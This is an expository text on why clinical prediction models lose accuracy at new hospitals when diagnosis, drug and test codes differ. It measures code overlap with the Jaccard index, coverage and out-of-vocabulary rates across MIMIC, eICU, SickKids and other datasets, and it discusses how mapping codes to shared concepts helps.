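Let $A$ be the set of distinct codes at the source hospital and $B$ the set at the target hospital. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared codes by the number that occur at either hospital:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad |A \cup B| = |A| + |B| - |A \cap B|.$$

The measure of overlap between two hospitals' code lists is 0 if they share no codes and 1 if the lists are identical. For the diagnosis codes of two Kaiser Permanente regions, it is 0.56.

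The Jaccard index cannot exceed the size of the smaller list divided by the size of the larger. *xMICD* (2026), a paper on representing diagnosis codes, reports 10,509 distinct codes for emergency visits in MIMIC-IV and 811 in eICU, after converting all ICD-9 codes to ICD-10. Even if MIMIC-IV contained all 811 eICU codes, the index would be only 811/10,509, or 0.08. That would suggest an almost complete mismatch, although the vocabulary of a model trained on MIMIC-IV would include every eICU code. Mixing ICD versions also lowers the maximum. Between MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, the highest possible index is 0.79 if the comparison covers only ICD-9 codes, and 0.24 if MIMIC-IV's list also includes ICD-10 codes.

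The index can be low even between two sets of records from one hospital that use the same terminology. In the ICD-10 version of *Mimic-IV-ICD*, the training records contain 25,230 distinct codes and the test records 9,159, out of 26,096 in the whole collection. At least 8,293 codes must therefore be in both sets, so the index is between 0.32 and 0.36. The test set is smaller, so it contains fewer of the rare codes.

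Coverage avoids this problem by dividing by one hospital's list at a time:

$$C_{\text{source}} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}, \qquad C_{\text{target}} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|}.$$

Target coverage is the share of the target hospital's codes that appear in the model's training data. In the *Mimic-IV-ICD* example, where the training records are the source and the test records are the target, it is at least 90%. Source coverage is the share of the model's codes that the target hospital uses. If it is low, many of the model's inputs will be zero for every patient at the new hospital, and the model may treat those zeros as if nobody had ordered the tests or given the drugs.

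### The out-of-vocabulary rate

The Jaccard index and coverage give every code the same weight. The out-of-vocabulary rate weights each code by its use, and so measures how much of the target hospital's data a fixed-vocabulary model has never seen. If $n(c)$ is the number of events at the target hospital with code $c$, the rate is

$$\text{OOV} = \frac{\sum_{c \in B \setminus A} n(c)}{\sum_{c \in B} n(c)},$$

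where $B \setminus A$ is the set of codes that occur only at the target. A simple identity connects it to target coverage:

$$\text{OOV} = (1 - C_{\text{target}}) \times \frac{\text{average number of events per unknown code}}{\text{average number of events per code}}.$$

Suppose a target hospital has 1,000 codes and the model's vocabulary includes 900 of them. If the 100 missing codes are the bedside observations that nurses enter every hour, they might account for 60% of events. Coverage is then 90%, but the out-of-vocabulary rate is 60%. At another hospital, the model's vocabulary might include only 100 of 1,000 codes, but those could be the most common ones and account for 80% of events. Coverage is then 10% and the out-of-vocabulary rate is 20%.

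Differences this large are plausible because most codes are rare. The older of MIMIC-III's two record systems, CareVue, has 15,909 codes by Naumann's definition, and 10,034 of them (63%) occurred in fewer than five patients. Together, these rare codes can produce at most 40,136 patient-code pairs, fewer than the 54,732 that would come from just three codes shared by all 18,244 patients.

Even a low out-of-vocabulary rate can affect most patients. The 339,989 MIMIC patients in the *PORTER* study have 181 million events, an average of 533 each. If 1% of events had unknown codes and these fell at random, 99.5% of patients with 533 events would have at least one. Unknown codes probably cluster in certain patients, so the real share would be lower. The share of patients with unknown codes is still worth reporting separately, because reweighting cannot represent these patients.

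### Differences in how often hospitals use the same codes

A hospital can use every code on the source hospital's list and still use the codes at very different rates. The total variation distance measures this. Let $p(c)$ be the share of the source hospital's events that have code $c$, and $q(c)$ the share at the target:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{c \in A \cup B} |p(c) - q(c)|.$$

The total variation distance between two hospitals' code frequencies is the share of one hospital's events that would have to change code for the frequencies to match. It is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when the hospitals share no codes.

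Both Kaiser regions use all five of the cataract codes tabulated earlier, so the Jaccard index is 1 and the out-of-vocabulary rate is 0. But the code for an artificial lens, Z96.1, makes up 58.8% of the five codes' uses in Washington and 71.5% in the Northwest region. The code for a past cataract extraction from the right eye, Z98.41, makes up 6.5% in Washington and 0.3% in the Northwest. The distance between the two regions' shares over all five codes is 0.14.

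The distance is at least as large as the out-of-vocabulary rate. Half the sum of absolute differences equals the sum of $q(c) - p(c)$ over the codes that the target uses more than the source, and a code that the source never uses contributes its whole share $q(c)$. The rest of the distance comes from codes that both hospitals use but the target uses more. The distance does not separate differences in coding habits from differences in patients, so a large eye clinic at one hospital would also increase it.

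### Emergency records in Boston and Los Angeles

In *Clinical decision support using pseudo-notes from multiple streams of EHR data*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 400,019 emergency visits from MIMIC-IV and found that it did much worse on 947,028 visits at UCLA Health in Los Angeles. In the earlier version of the paper, they looked for the reason by drawing Venn diagrams of the distinct values in the two databases, one column at a time.

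| Column | Contents | The researchers' reading of the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival transport | How the patient arrived, such as by ambulance | Notable differences, but not substantial ones |
| Race | The recorded category | Notable differences, but not substantial ones |
| ICD code | The diagnosis code | Notable differences that may have contributed to the failure |
| ICD title | The name of the diagnosis | Notable differences that may have contributed to the failure |
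| Drug name | Drugs that staff dispensed during the visit | Notable differences that may have contributed to the failure |
| Chief complaint | The patient's reason for coming, in free text | Differences that the researchers expected and that may have contributed |

The UCLA data, unlike the Boston data, do not list the drugs that patients were already taking, so that part of the record could not be compared. Blood pressure, pulse and other numeric readings had similar distributions at both sites. Lee, Jain and colleagues therefore attributed the failure mainly to the text and category columns.

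The diagrams are weak evidence for that explanation. The patients also differed, with a median age of 56 in Boston and 42 in Los Angeles, and 39.5% of the Boston visits ended in admission compared with 25.3% of the UCLA visits. The model takes in text instead of code numbers, so it may still be able to use a diagnosis title it has never seen. The researchers did not check whether predictions were worse for visits with unfamiliar values.

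The 2025 paper attributes the poor transfer to "little conceptual overlap" between the institutions, but the diagrams compare exact values rather than concepts. "Abd pain" and "abdominal pain" would count as two values even though they are one concept. The complaint column also combines several complaints in one entry, as in "abd pain, abdominal distention", so two entries match only if they list the same complaints in the same order with the same spelling. With 100 complaints, there are 9,900 possible ordered pairs. Splitting the entries at the commas before comparing them would give a fairer count.

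The number of visits also affects how many values the two lists share. Suppose both hospitals use a certain code for one visit in a million on average. The code has a 33% chance of appearing in the Boston data and a 61% chance of appearing in the UCLA data, which cover more than twice as many visits. It has a 20% chance of appearing in both and a 54% chance of appearing in exactly one. For a large set of such codes, the Jaccard index would be about 0.27, even though the hospitals code in the same way.

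Researchers could estimate this effect by randomly splitting one hospital's records into two sets, with the same numbers of visits as the two hospitals, and measuring the overlap between the sets. This is roughly the highest overlap they could expect between two hospitals with identical habits. A common alternative is to drop rare codes before counting, but the measured overlap then depends on the threshold.

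### Two record systems in one hospital

MIMIC-III provides a cleaner comparison because the hospital stayed the same while its record system changed. Naumann compared 18,244 adults whose first intensive care stay was under CareVue, used from 2001 to 2008, with 12,701 whose first stay was under its successor, MetaVision, used from 2008 to 2012. These counts exclude 120 patients whose stays spanned the change. The code lists covered the first 24 hours in intensive care and left out codes that occurred in fewer than five patients.

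The study also converted the codes, by matching their text descriptions, to concepts from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which links many medical vocabularies.

| Unit | CareVue | MetaVision | Shared | Jaccard index | Coverage of CareVue | Coverage of MetaVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item codes | 5,875 | 2,438 | 2,118 | 0.34 | 36% | 87% |
| UMLS concepts | 3,660 | 2,192 | 2,052 | 0.54 | 56% | 94% |

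The Jaccard index between the two sets of item codes is 0.34, even though 87% of MetaVision's codes also occur in CareVue. The index is low mainly because 3,757 codes occur only in CareVue, compared with 320 that occur only in MetaVision. CareVue let staff type item descriptions freely, so it accumulated misspellings and inconsistent abbreviations, each of which can add a code.

The 87% could mislead a hospital that had trained a model on CareVue and wanted to use it on MetaVision. The shared codes include laboratory tests, microbiology tests and prescriptions, which both systems code in similar ways, but bedside charting changed. Naumann notes that applying a model trained on one system's codes to the other effectively excludes most of the charted events. Nitroglycerin infusions would be among the events lost. A report by domain would probably show high coverage for laboratory tests and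 very low coverage for charted observations.

Removing rare codes raised the index. Before the removal, CareVue had 15,909 codes and MetaVision 5,190, so the index could not have exceeded 5,190/15,909, or 0.33. The choice of patients mattered much less. When the study excluded everyone who died or left in the two days after the first 24 hours, the index stayed at 0.34 for item codes and 0.54 for concepts.

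Mapping to concepts raised the index from 0.34 to 0.54, even though the number of shared entries fell from 2,118 to 2,052. The index rose only because the union shrank from 6,195 codes to 3,800 concepts as groups of CareVue codes merged into single concepts. Models that used concepts also transferred better in both directions, so the mapping removed some real mismatch.

The concept figures could still overstate how much the two systems have in common. The software often linked one description to several concepts, so that "ankle brachial index left", a measurement of blood flow in the left leg, became "ankle brachial index" and "left". If the other system records any measurement on the left side, "left" counts as shared, even if that system lacks the ankle measurement. Matching errors can also make the figures too low. Naumann suspects that the software misread some of CareVue's short descriptions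 and so missed concepts that both systems contain.

### Two hospitals that both use OMOP

Guo, Vettese and colleagues compared SickKids with MIMIC-IV after converting both to OMOP. SickKids had 19,686 distinct event descriptions and MIMIC had 36,524. The two shared 1,153, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.02. The shared descriptions make up 5.9% of the SickKids list and 3.2% of the MIMIC list.

Some of the mismatch comes from differences between the patients. The median age at admission was 7 at SickKids and 54 in Boston, and many adult diagnoses and drugs seldom occur in children. Some of it probably comes from differences in how detailed the records and conversions are. The event descriptions also include a drug's route and any non-numeric test result, so two hospitals can share a concept but describe it differently. A count of matching descriptions cannot show how much of the mismatch comes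 from each cause.

About 3% of the distinct MIMIC descriptions (1,153) also appear in the SickKids vocabulary, but they probably account for at least 31% of MIMIC events. That 31% is the share of MIMIC events whose tokens were in the vocabulary of the fixed-vocabulary model from SickKids. Tokens differ from descriptions because they can also include a range of numeric values. Both depend on the same OMOP concept, however, so an event with a shared token should normally have a shared description too.

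In the same study, researchers described the same patients and events in the SickKids records twice, once with OMOP names and once with the names in the hospital's own database. The hospital's names produced 523,724 distinct descriptions, of which two matched an OMOP description, so the Jaccard index was about 0.000004. Exact matching missed nearly every synonym. A low index alone is therefore not evidence that two hospitals treat different patients or treat them differently.

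### Codes that matter to the model

Exact matching also overstates overlap when it counts a code as shared even though its meaning differs between hospitals. SickKids and Stanford both use the diagnosis code for low platelets, but Stanford enters it for a far larger share of affected children. The total variation distance would reflect that difference in frequency, but it cannot detect a difference in meaning when the frequencies are the same.

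In the lactate example, the hypothetical Hospital A tests 17% of its patients, and 47% of those tested are severely ill. Suppose another hospital with equally ill patients also tests 17% of them, but picks them at random for a quality audit. Only 10% of those tested there would be severely ill, the same as among all its patients. Both hospitals record the same order code at the same frequency, so every measure in this section would show a perfect match.

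Coverage can also mislead because a model may depend heavily on a few codes. In the study of feverish patients in Seoul, the most informative orders were for three tests of heart and muscle damage. If a target hospital recorded those three under local codes but shared every other code on a list of 300 tests, coverage would still be 99%. Conversely, losing many events may do little harm. After researchers fitted its final prediction step to MIMIC patients, the SickKids model that dropped 69% of MIMIC events had a mean AUROC only 0.04 below that of a model trained on MIMIC.

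None of these studies weights codes by their importance to a model, but the calculation would be simple. Let $w(c)$ be the importance of code $c$ in the source hospital's model. For a logistic regression on counts, it could be the absolute value of the code's coefficient multiplied by the standard deviation of its count at the source. The proposed measure is the share of importance that belongs to codes the target hospital never uses:

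$$L = \frac{\sum_{c \in A \setminus B} w(c)}{\sum_{c \in A} w(c)}.$$

If the three missing tests held 40% of the total importance, $L$ would be 0.40 while coverage remained at 99%. $L$ can also mislead. A model may split the importance of one treatment between two codes, as it might with 30049 and 30121 for nitroglycerin, so that each looks minor. Two codes that carry nearly the same information also share importance, and losing one might do no harm because the other remains.

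A more direct check would be to delete every code that the target hospital lacks from the source hospital's test records and measure how far the model's AUROC falls. The patients and their outcomes stay the same, so only the deletion can cause the fall. Unlike $L$, this check accounts for codes that can substitute for one another. It requires the target hospital's list of codes but not its patient data, and the source hospital could run it before anybody installs the model. Neither calculation can measure the value of a code that only the target hospital uses, because no patient at the source has it.

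## What a model does with codes it has never seen

How far an unseen code changes a patient's predicted risk depends on how the software turns records into inputs.

### Empty columns, flags and dropped tokens

Suppose the source hospital records lactate under code A and the target hospital records it under code B. A patient at the target hospital has a lactate of 6 mmol/L, about three times the upper limit of normal.

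If the model takes in a table of columns, the program that fills the table skips the result because there is no column for B. It finds no entry under A either, so the lactate column is empty. Most models cannot compute with an empty cell, so the program fills it with a number. A column of counts gets a zero, as if nobody had measured lactate. A column of values usually gets the average or median among the source hospital's patients, which makes this patient's lactate look unremarkable. Some tree-based methods, such as XGBoost, accept empty cells and send the patient down whichever branch worked best in training for patients without a lactate result.

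Many developers add a flag column that holds 1 if staff measured lactate and 0 if they did not. Flags help at the source hospital because clinicians order many tests when they suspect illness. At the hypothetical Hospital A in the earlier lactate example, only 2.4% of patients without an order are severely ill. If the model's vocabulary lacks the target hospital's lactate code, the flag is 0 for every patient there. A model that relied on the flag alone would then predict a 2.4% chance of severe illness for all of them, even if 10% were severely ill.

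There is still a theoretical case for flags. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, study two sites whose data differ only in how entries go missing. They show that flags reduce the problem to covariate shift, which reweighting can address. Without flags, when entries go missing completely at random, the best linear model from the source can do arbitrarily worse at the target than always predicting the average. But if a 0 means "the clinicians saw no need" at one hospital and "the software could not read the code" at the other, the problem is concept shift and the reduction to covariate shift does not hold.

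A model that takes tokens as input looks up each code in a table of vectors, which has no row for B. The software may drop the event, as Guo, Vettese and colleagues did with the 69% of MIMIC events that their fixed-vocabulary model from SickKids could not represent. The patient's sequence is then the same as if nobody had ordered the test. The software may instead replace B with a single "unknown" token that stands for every unfamiliar code. This still records that something happened at 06:40, but a lactate result, a nitroglycerin infusion and a change of dressing all get the same vector. If no training event used the unknown token, its vector keeps its random starting values. Developers can avoid this by assigning rare codes to the token during training, and the vector then reflects patients with rare codes.

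None of these designs produces an error message. The input has the required shape, and the output is a number between 0 and 1.

*Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model* (Agius, Riis-Jensen and colleagues, 2024) describes moving a Danish model from a research database to a live record system. The model uses 84 variables to predict whether a patient newly diagnosed with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a blood cancer, will have a serious infection or need treatment within two years. Two of its three most important inputs are the stage of the disease and a genetic marker called IGHV. Stage was missing for no patients in the research data but for 72% in the live system, and the share missing IGHV rose from 21% to 91%. A score for how well patients manage daily life was missing for everyone in the live system. Hospital staff had mostly recorded this information, but in a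 form that the software could not read.

The model still gave a prediction for every patient. It used "unknown" flags for the stage and the marker, zero counts for tests with no results, and medians where an algorithm could not accept missing values. By contrast, a standard score for the same disease requires all five of its variables, so it could be calculated for only 7 of 1,099 patients, which made the missing data obvious.

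Accuracy fell in the live system, where 58% of the patients whom the model confidently classed as high-risk had the outcome, compared with 72% in the research data. Part of the fall may be due to differences between the patients, since the outcome was less common in the live test (31% compared with 39%). The number of missing inputs did not distinguish right predictions from wrong ones, and Agius and colleagues attribute the loss to gaps in the key variables. Only a quarter of the model's predictions in the live system counted as high-confidence. A confidence score for each prediction is a useful warning sign, but most models don't provide one.

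Without such a signal, a hospital has to compare predictions with outcomes. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside a live record system, reports a silent trial in which 12 models made predictions that clinicians did not act on. Their AUROCs were generally several percentage points lower than on past data. Suggested causes include imperfect mappings between the two data sources and inputs that were unavailable at prediction time.

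### A patient with three risk factors

To see the size of the effect, suppose a small logistic regression predicts death in hospital from three inputs, each 1 if present and 0 if not: a high lactate, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) and a ventilator.

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = -3 + 1.2\,x_{\text{lactate}} + 1.5\,x_{\text{vasopressor}} + 0.8\,x_{\text{ventilator}}$$

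A patient at the target hospital has all three. The table gives the predicted risk when the model recognises all the codes and when it doesn't.

| Codes that the model recognises | $z$ | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, vasopressor and ventilator | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Lactate and ventilator | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| Ventilator only | −2.2 | 0.10 |

The patient is equally ill in every row. A ward that reviews everyone above 30% would review this patient only in the first case.

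Losing a code can also make the predicted risk too high, because some test orders, such as those for routine check-ups, are associated with better survival. A model would give such a code a negative weight, so the prediction would rise without it.

### Effects on ranking and on calibration

Losing a code can harm the ranking of patients only if some of them have the code and others don't. In a unit where every patient is on a ventilator, losing the ventilator code lowers $z$ by 0.8 for everyone. The order of the patients stays the same, and so does the AUROC. Every predicted risk is too low, but adding 0.8 to the intercept corrects them all.

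Losing the vasopressor code is worse because only some patients have it. Suppose 1,000 patients at the target all have a high lactate and a ventilator, 300 of them are on a vasopressor, and the model's risks would be exactly right if it recognised every code. If the 300 have a risk of 62% and the other 700 have a risk of 27%, about 375 of the 1,000 will die. Without the vasopressor code, the model predicts a risk of 27% for all 1,000, well below the actual 37.5%, so it is badly calibrated. It also can no longer separate the patients, so the AUROC within this group falls from 0.66 to 0.50.

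Filling the column with the source hospital's average makes the average predicted risk more accurate. If 30% of that hospital's patients were on a vasopressor, the program would enter 0.3 for everyone and predict a risk of 0.37, which is close to the correct average for the group. But the AUROC within the group stays at 0.50, because every patient still gets the same prediction. Recalibration can also correct the average risk of these 1,000 patients, but it cannot identify the 300 who are on a vasopressor.

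A lost code can also reverse the order of two patients ranked by predicted risk. Suppose the predicted risk is 0.18 for a patient whose only risk factor is the vasopressor and 0.14 for one whose only risk factor is a high lactate. Without the vasopressor code, the first patient's predicted risk falls to 0.05, below the second's, which does not change.

### One hospital before and after a new record system

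The clearest measurement of these effects comes from the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-III, which replaced CareVue with MetaVision in 2008. The item number for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045. Researchers who use the public data cannot easily study the change year by year, because the curators shift each patient's dates to protect privacy. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) obtained permission to use the true years for *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*.

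The study used the first 24 hours of data from 21,877 first stays in intensive care, each at least 36 hours long, to predict death in intensive care (7.4% of patients) or a stay of more than three days (47.1%). The inputs were 7 demographic columns and 181 laboratory tests and vital signs, averaged for each hour. More than 90% of the hourly cells were empty, so each measurement had three columns: the latest value carried forward, a flag for whether staff had measured it in that hour, and the time since the last measurement. After the change of system, the columns for item 211 would look as if nobody had measured the patient's heart rate all day.

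The researchers compared four ways of representing the 181 items:

- Raw: each item number keeps its own columns.
- Principal component analysis (PCA): a statistical method compresses the 543 columns for each hour into 68 weighted sums that retain as much of the variation as possible.
- Automatic concepts: software matches each item's description to UMLS concepts, much as in Naumann's comparison.
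- Clinical groups: people with clinical knowledge sort the items into 68 groups, convert the values to a common unit and average them. Items 211 and 220045 both go into "heart rate". Three CareVue items and one MetaVision item form "white blood cell count".

The researchers also varied the training data. In one regime, they split the patients at random regardless of year, which was the usual practice with MIMIC-III. In the other three, they trained the model on earlier patients and tested it on each year from 2003. In the first of these, they trained it once, on 2001–2002 data, as if a hospital had installed it and never updated it. In the second, they retrained it every year on only the previous year's patients, which kept the data recent but limited the number of patients. In the third, the full-history regime, they retrained it every year on all earlier patients.

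Two of the four types of model, logistic regression and random forests (which average the votes of many decision trees), received the 24 hours as one long row. The other two, the LSTM and the GRU-D, are neural networks that read the hours in order, and the GRU-D has a built-in way of handling missing values. The table gives the AUROC for predicting death. "Year by year" is the average over the test years in the full-history regime, and "largest fall" is the drop from the first test year to the worst later one.

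| Model | Raw: random split | Raw: year by year | Raw: largest fall | Groups: random split | Groups: year by year | Groups: largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.07 |

When the record system changed, the models using raw codes deteriorated rapidly, and the random forest's AUROC fell by as much as 0.29. With the 68 clinical groups, the largest fall was 0.06. Both versions had the same patients, outcomes and training years, so the difference must come from how the researchers represented the codes. The remaining 0.06 could reflect imperfect groups or real changes in care. For example, staff began to record one blood pressure item much more often in 2004, for reasons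 unrelated to the new system.

Even when retrained on all earlier years of data, most models using raw codes were slow to recover. Only the GRU-D began to improve, after about two years of data from the new system. When a model was first tested on data from the new system, the columns for item 220045 had been empty in every training record, so training could not have given them a useful weight. In the following years, records from the new system were still a minority of the training data.

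The same reasoning explains why PCA did consistently worse than raw codes over time. Its 68 sums draw on columns that varied in the training data, which excludes columns that were empty then. When the new system arrived, the columns used in the sums became empty. The automatic concepts helped logistic regression and the GRU-D somewhat, but not the random forest or the LSTM.

Random splits hid this problem because they put patients from before and after 2008 into both the training and the test data. The model learned weights for both 211 and 220045, and the test contained no unfamiliar codes. The random forest scored 0.82 on raw codes, only slightly below its 0.86 with clinical groups. When tested year by year, it scored 0.76 on raw codes and 0.85 with clinical groups. A hospital that relied on the random split would have concluded that grouping the codes was hardly worth the work.

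Some of the benefit of grouping is unrelated to new codes. Logistic regression gained 0.14 from grouping even on random splits, probably because merging items reduced the share of empty cells from over 90% to 78%. The largest falls are therefore better evidence about unseen codes than the average scores are.

Predictions of a long stay worsened less. The random forest's AUROC fell by at most 0.10 on raw codes and 0.03 on grouped codes, although it had less room to fall because it was only about 0.70 on random splits. The GRU-D's performance declined more slowly for patients with private insurance than for those on Medicaid, the American public programme for people with low incomes, but this finding is weaker because results for small groups of patients were erratic.

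Nestor and colleagues did not measure calibration, but they cite an earlier study of kidney injury in which models largely kept their performance over nine years while their calibration got worse. The clinical groups apply only to MIMIC-III, so another hospital would need clinicians to define its own.

### A model from Toronto on patients in Boston

A newer study, *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), reports a far smaller loss with far more unfamiliar data. The researchers trained an EHR foundation model on 169 million events from about 2 million patients at SickKids to predict the next event in each patient's record, which requires no outcome labels. They then applied the model to MIMIC-IV. Both hospitals' records were in OMOP form, but the model had never seen the tokens for 69.8% of MIMIC events. For events without a numeric value,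 the share was over 85%.

A shared data model did not prevent this, partly because the best-performing version again used tokens that combined each concept with its details. The study also tested a version with separate tokens for the concept and its details. That version needed fewer than half as many distinct tokens (10,889 instead of 25,263) but did slightly worse on MIMIC, with a mean AUROC of 0.808 compared with 0.815, so a smaller vocabulary was not enough to improve the transfer.

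The researchers kept the pretrained network fixed and used it to summarize each MIMIC admission as 768 numbers. They then trained a logistic regression to predict the outcome from those numbers. For comparison, they trained a second network of the same design from scratch on MIMIC. The table shows the AUROC for 8 of the 13 prediction tasks, using the best version of each model.

| Outcome in MIMIC | Network from SickKids | Network from MIMIC |
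|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.883 | 0.932 |
| Stay of 7 days or more | 0.785 | 0.833 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.816 | 0.852 |
| High platelets | 0.775 | 0.834 |
| Low glucose | 0.764 | 0.815 |
| Low haemoglobin | 0.849 | 0.876 |
| High glucose | 0.920 | 0.935 |
| High haemoglobin | 0.723 | 0.659 |
| Mean of all 13 tasks | 0.815 | 0.842 |

The mean loss in AUROC is 0.027, but one unusual task lowers it. High haemoglobin is the only task on which the SickKids network did better, and the AUROC for this task is very uncertain because high haemoglobin occurred in only 88 of 58,403 admissions. Without it, the mean AUROC is 0.823 for the SickKids network and 0.858 for the MIMIC network, a loss of 0.035. The loss is larger still for death in hospital, where the MIMIC network puts 6.8% of pairs of patients in the wrong order and the SickKids network puts 11.7%.

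Even so, a loss of 0.035 is small for a model that ignored 70% of the data. One reason is that the final classifier, a logistic regression, trained on MIMIC admissions, so it could learn how the network's summaries related to deaths in Boston, even if those summaries meant something different in Toronto. In the three-factor example, refitting the model at the target hospital would raise the intercept and give more weight to lactate and the ventilator to make up for the missing vasopressor code. The predicted risks would be right on average, but patients who differ only in the vasopressor would still get the same prediction.

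A classifier trained on local labels can still predict outcomes when the vectors for event descriptions carry no meaning. Guo, Vettese and colleagues gave every description a random vector, trained the network on the OMOP names for SickKids events, and tested it on the hospital's own names, which were almost entirely different. With local labels for the classifier, the mean AUROC was still 0.780. The same name always had the same vector, so the classifier could learn which patterns went with which outcomes, and the events kept their numeric values and times.

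The other reason is that the familiar events carried useful information. They made up about 30% of the total, or 159 of an average patient's 526 events. More than 85% of the events without numbers were unfamiliar, so the unfamiliar share of numeric events must have been below the overall 69.8%. Laboratory results and vital signs were therefore lost least often, and 10 of the 13 tasks were to predict an abnormal laboratory result. Other events can also make up for a lost code. For example, low blood pressure readings and repeated blood tests can partly replace a vasopressor code.

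Guo, Lee and colleagues say that their experiment confounds the effects of vocabulary, patients (children in Toronto, adults in Boston) and institution, so it cannot show how much of the remaining loss comes from vocabulary. One result suggests that local practice matters separately. Adding the stages of hospital work to the SickKids records, such as when staff ordered a test and when they took the sample, raised the AUROC there by 0.007. It made no difference on MIMIC, whose records lack those stages.

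### Using the model without local labels

The loss was up to 0.29 in the Boston study and about 0.03 in the Toronto study. The main difference between them is that the Boston classifier learned from the old codes and then had to make predictions from the new ones, while the Toronto classifier learned from the target hospital's own outcomes before testing. An out-of-vocabulary rate of 70% can therefore occur with either a small loss or a large one.

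Neither study tested another institution's model at a hospital with no labelled outcomes of its own. Nestor and colleagues' patients all came from one hospital, with the same staff and much the same care before and after the record system changed, and three of their four regimes either trained on data from both systems or retrained every year. The 2001–2002 regime is closest, but a second hospital would differ in its patients and protocols as well as its codes. Guo, Lee and colleagues had tens of thousands of labelled admissions from the target hospital. They could have trained the classifier for death on SickKids outcomes and applied it to MIMIC unchanged, but they do not report doing so.

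Related evidence suggests that the loss in performance could be large. In *Foundation models for electronic health records*, Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025) trained a network and its classifiers on MIMIC-IV and applied them to the University of Chicago's medical centre with no local labels. The AUROC fell from 0.795 to 0.529, barely above chance, for a later move to intensive care, and from 0.853 to 0.610 for mechanical ventilation. For death in hospital it fell only from 0.902 to 0.878. The researchers had converted both hospitals' records to the same broad categories, so unseen codes cannot explain most of these losses. The Chicago patients also came from the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic, when rules for intensive care beds and ventilators were changing. Unseen codes would have added to the losses, which were already severe for two of the outcomes.

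A network that predicts the diagnoses at a patient's next visit directly, and so needs no separate classifier, gave a more favourable result. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026) describes training this network on records from NYU Langone in New York and applying it to Stanford's EHRSHOT data without any Stanford labels. It was competitive on some of the six diagnoses tested, but the best model trained on Stanford's full set of labels had a higher AUROC on all six.

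## Mapping local codes to shared concepts

Before its records reach a model, a hospital can translate unfamiliar codes into concepts that the source hospital also uses. In the nitroglycerin example, the three item numbers in MIMIC-III and the text label in eICU would all become one concept for the drug. The model then trains on concepts and never receives a local code.

### The steps of mapping

Each local item goes through the same four steps:

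1. Gather whatever identifies the item: its description, unit, sample type, the panel it belongs to and some typical values.
2. Search a standard terminology for concepts that might match.
3. Choose among the candidates.
4. Rewrite the records, adding up the counts of items that now share a concept and converting their values to one unit.

Laboratory tests need the most information in step 1. A LOINC concept has six attributes, including the substance measured, the sample and the method. According to *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units*, a single field rarely contains all six. For example, the description may be just "glucose", with the sample type (blood or urine) in another field.

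Software can do much of step 2. Usagi, a free tool from the OHDSI collaboration, ranks candidate concepts mainly by how few letters differ between their names and the local code's name, according to *Large Language Models for Automating Clinical Trial Criteria Conversion*.

Step 3 often takes clinical knowledge. In *Harmonizing patient health data into the OMOP common data model*, a case study from a hospital in Cameroon, Usagi returned pulmonary tuberculosis, extrapulmonary tuberculosis and a tuberculous abscess of the lung as candidates for the local term "TPM-", and the researchers had to determine its meaning from the clinical context. English abbreviations can be ambiguous too. "PHTN" can stand for pulmonary hypertension, portal hypertension or pre-hypertension, as Tripathi, Fritz and colleagues (2022) note in *Deep Learning to Jointly Schema Match, Impute, and Transform Databases*.

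For step 4, let $x_j$ be the number of times local item $j$ occurs in a patient's record, and let $g(j)$ be the set of concepts that the mapping assigns to it. The new count for concept $k$ is

$$x'_k = \sum_{j:\,k \in g(j)} x_j.$$

After this step, the three patients who each received one nitroglycerin infusion have identical count vectors, and the untreated patient is at a distance of 1 from each of them. The program also has to convert two items' values to the same unit before merging them, as with the glucose readings from Toronto and California.

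### Software that matches descriptions

Naumann's comparison of MIMIC-III's two record systems was part of a test of automatic mapping that Naumann, Jen Gong, Peter Szolovits and John Guttag first published in 2017. The inputs were counts of every kind of event in a patient's first 24 hours of intensive care. The researchers deliberately left out test results and vital signs, which would have improved the predictions but obscured the effect of the codes.

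cTAKES, the program that matched item descriptions to UMLS concepts, often found several concepts in one description, such as "ankle brachial index left". The researchers therefore compared three rules for choosing which concepts to keep.

| Rule | Concepts kept |
|---|---|
| All | ankle; brachial; index; left; ankle brachial index |
| Spanning | ankle brachial index; left |
| Longest | ankle brachial index |

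The spanning rule drops any concept that lies inside a longer match. The choice of rule determines how much two hospitals' records can overlap. Suppose a patient has one "ischemic stroke" entry and two "hemorrhagic stroke" entries. The "all" rule gives a count of 3 for "stroke" as well as counts for the specific types, so this patient shares a feature with one whose hospital records only "stroke". The other two rules give no count for "stroke" alone. But the "all" rule also produces a column for "index", which has no clinical meaning. The spanning rule predicted outcomes at least as well as the other two, and the researchers used it for the transfer tests.

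The researchers gave more weight to events that were frequent in one patient but rare across patients, then trained a logistic regression on one record system and tested it on the other. Every model also received SAPS II, a standard score of how ill a patient is. The outcomes were death in hospital and a stay of more than 11.3 days, the cutoff for the longest quarter of stays. The researchers also varied the gap between the end of the first day and the start of the prediction period. A longer gap excluded more of the easy cases, such as patients whose records already included "comfort measures only".

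The table gives the AUROC for a long stay, with a 24-hour gap, for models trained on CareVue and tested on MetaVision.

| Codes in the model | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All CareVue item codes | 0.70 | 0.69–0.71 |
| Only item codes that both systems use | 0.74 | 0.73–0.75 |
| UMLS concepts | 0.77 | 0.76–0.78 |

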